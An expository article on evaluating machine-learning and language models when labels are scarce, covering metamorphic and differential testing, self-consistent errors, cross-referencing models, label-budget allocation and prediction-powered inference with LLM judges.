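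But some of these failures were false alarms. When the researchers examined 967 failures by hand, they found that only 62 per cent were real faults. Often the alteration had changed the question too much, such as by turning "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the question had several right answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that switches from one word to the other is not wrong. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the tool used in the study, reports false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task.

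Running the checks takes only two or three calls to the model per question. Somebody still has to read the alarms, more than a third of which are false, although the 2025 paper describes the checks as requiring no human effort. The failures they find are also difficult to repair. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed test of an ordinary program leads to a particular piece of code, while the cause of a language model's failure may be spread over billions of parameters.

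Repeated sampling has a similar weakness, because it can't detect an error that a model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's most likely answer to a question and 15 random samples. They call an error self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same wrong thing. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. So as these models improve, repeated sampling misses a growing share of their remaining errors.

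Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across those groups. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because there is no spread to measure when all the samples agree. A more informative result is that the model's own probability for its answer also did badly on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

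A second model helps to detect errors that a model repeats consistently. Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B always gave that answer too on only 9.6 per cent of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that 60 per cent of wrong answers matched on the HELM leaderboard, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and those questions offered a few fixed options. The 9.6 per cent is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

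### The comparative study of 2022

Ahuja and colleagues describe their paper as a first comparative study of techniques for testing deep learning models. Besides differential and metamorphic testing, it reviews three others:

- Mutation testing damages a trained model or its training data slightly, to see whether the test set detects the damage.
- Combinatorial testing tries to cover combinations of input values or of neuron outputs.
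- Adversarial perturbation testing searches for tiny changes to the input that make the model wrong.

The paper's experiments cover only metamorphic and mutation testing, on handwritten digits. For differential testing, it only cites a digit network's accuracy of 98.96 per cent after the use of DeepXplore, 0.95 points below the best model at the time.

For the metamorphic tests, the researchers rotated, shifted, sheared and zoomed the test pictures. The table shows some of the network's accuracy scores on the altered pictures. On the unaltered pictures, the network was 99.26 per cent accurate.

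| Alteration | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 30 degrees | 96.23% | 99.20% |
| Rotation, 90 degrees | 57.04% | 98.45% |
| Shift, 0.1 of the picture | 93.02% | 99.16% |
| Shift, 0.5 of the picture | 17.00% | 86.82% |
| Shear, 25 degrees | 98.10% | 99.13% |

A network trained only on ordinary digits performed poorly on heavily altered ones, and training on altered digits mostly solved the problem. Not every error in the table is a fault, because a large shift can push much of a digit out of the picture. The experiment also used the labels to calculate accuracy, so it measures the network's robustness but doesn't test whether metamorphic relations can replace labels.

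In the mutation tests, damaging 1 per cent of the network left its accuracy at 96 to 97 per cent. With 10 per cent damage, accuracy ranged from 32 to 95 per cent, depending on the kind of damage. Such results help a tester judge whether a test set can detect a damaged model, but the tester still needs an oracle to tell whether the original model's answers are right.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that, of the five techniques, only differential and metamorphic testing address the oracle problem. They recommend combining techniques, for example metamorphic with adversarial perturbation testing. The advice is sensible, but it is based on reasoning about what each technique can do. The paper reports no experiment comparing how many of the same faults each technique finds.

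### Which faults each approach finds

The table below compares the three approaches on four kinds of problem. "Heuristic checks" here means metamorphic relations, the model's own confidence and repeated sampling.

| Problem | Labelled random sample | Cross-referencing | Heuristic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable answer | Found if the sample contains an input that the model gets wrong | Found if another model answers differently | Often found |
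| Stable error of one model | Found if in the sample | Found | Usually missed |
| Shared error | Found if in the sample | Missed | Missed if the answer is also stable |
| Question with several right answers | False alarm if the label allows only one | False alarm if the models choose different ones | False alarm if the model switches between them |

Of the three methods, only labelled test sets can reveal every kind of error, but they reveal only errors on inputs in the sample. Cross-referencing and heuristic checks can cover millions of inputs, including generated ones, because a person needs to review only the alarms. Only a random labelled sample measures the error rate without assumptions about how the errors are related. A metamorphic test measures how often a relation fails, which can differ greatly from how often the model is wrong.

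The approaches also require different work from the owner. Labelling a test set mostly takes people's time, and each input adds more. The main work in cross-referencing is finding or making a comparable model, followed by labelling the disagreements. Heuristic checks are the easiest to start because they need only the model under test, though somebody still has to write relations that hold for the task.

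None of the three methods handles questions with several right answers well. The best remedy is to ask many people the same question and keep all their answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses datasets built this way, in which people may split 60 to 30 to 10 over whether one sentence implies another. A tester can then see that the question is disputed, but has to pay for many labels instead of one.

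Some tasks have an exact checker that makes labelled test sets, comparison models and heuristic checks unnecessary, though nobody has one for photographs of cars and faces. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If a model claims to have factored a large number, a computer can multiply the factors to check the answer.

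### Dividing a labelling budget

Cross-referencing and labelling work well together, because comparing models shows where errors are concentrated and labelling reveals errors that the comparison misses. Suppose classifiers A and B sort 10,000 photographs of cars and faces, and disagree on 600. The tester can label 1,000 of them and wants to find A's errors and estimate its error rate. Unknown to the tester, A is wrong on 300 of the disagreements, and both models are wrong on 200 of the 9,400 agreements. A's true error rate on these photographs is therefore 5 per cent.

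If the tester labels only the 600 disagreements and finds A wrong on 300 of them, those errors make up 3 per cent of all 10,000 photographs. This is a valid lower bound on A's error rate. It is too low as an estimate because it treats every agreement as correct, and labelling more disagreements can't fix that. A's 50 per cent error rate on the disagreements doesn't estimate its overall rate either, because the tester chose photographs on which at least one model had to be wrong.

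So the tester labels the 600 disagreements and spends the other 400 labels on randomly chosen agreements. Suppose nine of those 400 are errors. Scaling up to all 9,400 agreements gives 9,400 × 9/400, or about 212 shared errors, and the estimated error rate is

(300 + 212) / 10,000 ≈ 5.1 per cent.

The table compares this with other ways of spending the budget. The margins are for 95 per cent confidence.

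| Photographs labelled | A's errors found, on average | Estimate of A's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 50 | Within about 1.3 points |
| 600 disagreements only | 300 | Lower bound of 3% |
| 600 disagreements, 400 agreements | 309 | Within about 1.3 points |
| 200 disagreements, 800 agreements | 117 | Within about 1.0 point |

Labelling all the disagreements and 400 agreements gives about the same precision as 1,000 random labels, but finds six times as many errors. Labelling fewer disagreements and more agreements is better if the tester mainly wants to know the error rate, because there are so many agreements that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from them. In the last row, the tester chooses the 200 disagreements at random and scales up their errors in the same way.

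Heuristic checks can be part of the same audit. The tester could divide the cases where the models agree into two groups, according to whether A's answer changes after a small alteration to the input, and label a random sample of each. If shared errors are more common among the unstable answers, this finds more of them. The stable group still needs labels because it may also contain shared errors.

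### Adding many model judgements to a few labels

Recent methods apply the same idea to language models that judge answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the problem they address, which is that a small labelled set gives an imprecise estimate, while a judge's marks on a large set give a precise but biased one.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled set to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. In the version that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe, the estimated accuracy is

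(1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ),

where s̃ is the judge's mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and s is the true one. The first sum covers N answers that only the judge has marked, and the second covers n answers with labels. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of 10,000 answers. On 400 other answers, chosen at random, it accepts 91 per cent but a person accepts only 86. The judge is 5 points too generous, so the corrected accuracy is 85 per cent.

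The correction is necessary even if the judge is fairly accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's marks are right 85 per cent of the time, its bias can be up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, the uncorrected marks can therefore reliably rank only models whose accuracies differ by more than 30 points.

They also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. In the audit above, B is exactly as accurate as A. If the tester used B as the judge, 1,000 random labels would be only as useful as about 1,300 without a judge.

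Kim gives a formula for planning such a study. Let n* be the number of labels that would be enough without a judge, N the number of answers the judge marks, and π the share of those that people also mark. R² is the share of the variation in human marks that the judge's marks predict. The study is precise enough if

1/n* = (1/N) [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π].

With 20,000 answers scored by a judge whose R² is 0.7, the tester would need about 585 human labels instead of the 1,825 calculated earlier. Scoring more answers helps less and less, because the number of labels can't fall below 1,825 × (1 − R²), or 548. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the limit proved by Dorner and colleagues caps R² at 0.5, so the tester needs at least 913 labels.

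Real judges can be much less useful than this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 choose the better of two answers and compared its choices with people's. The two matched 68 per cent of the time, but their correlation was only 0.18, or an R² of about 0.03. Such a judge would reduce the number of labels needed by about 3 per cent. The paper therefore trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree.

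People can also concentrate on the answers that the judge is likely to get wrong. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) work out how often to ask a person, given the cost of a label and of a judgement. The best probability of labelling an input is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a cut-off above which a person should label every input. Each correction is then weighted by the inverse of the probability that its input was labelled, so a correction to an input with a 10 per cent chance of a label counts ten times.

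Every item must have some chance of being labelled, or the estimate can be biased. Labelling only disagreements breaks this rule because agreements then have no chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that if the judge's errors are too large, the tester should ignore it and pay only for labels. In practice, it is hard to predict where the judge will be wrong.

Allocating labels in this way may save little. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human marks well for half the answers (an R² of 0.8) and badly for the other half (0.3). The best allocation needs 94 human marks, while marking the same share of each half needs about 101. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9 per cent.

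Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from their outputs and a few labels. Their method, SSME, uses each classifier's probabilities instead of just its top answer. It estimates which combinations of probabilities are typical for each true class, then uses them to infer the likely labels of the unlabelled inputs. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled inputs, its accuracy estimates on five yes-or-no tasks were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method.

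With 20 labels, SSME's average error was 5.6 times smaller than that of an estimate from the labels alone. It was 3.0 times smaller with 50 labels and 1.6 times smaller with 100. The method is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, but so few labels are unlikely to reveal errors that the classifiers share. If all the classifiers are confidently wrong on the same 2 per cent of inputs, 20 random labels have a one-in-three chance of including any of those inputs.

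Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem either. Li and colleagues gave 32 language models tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The models' errors overlapped so much that all 32 were worth only about two independent votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but more different ones improved the majority vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But Li and colleagues needed human labels to find out which replacements helped.
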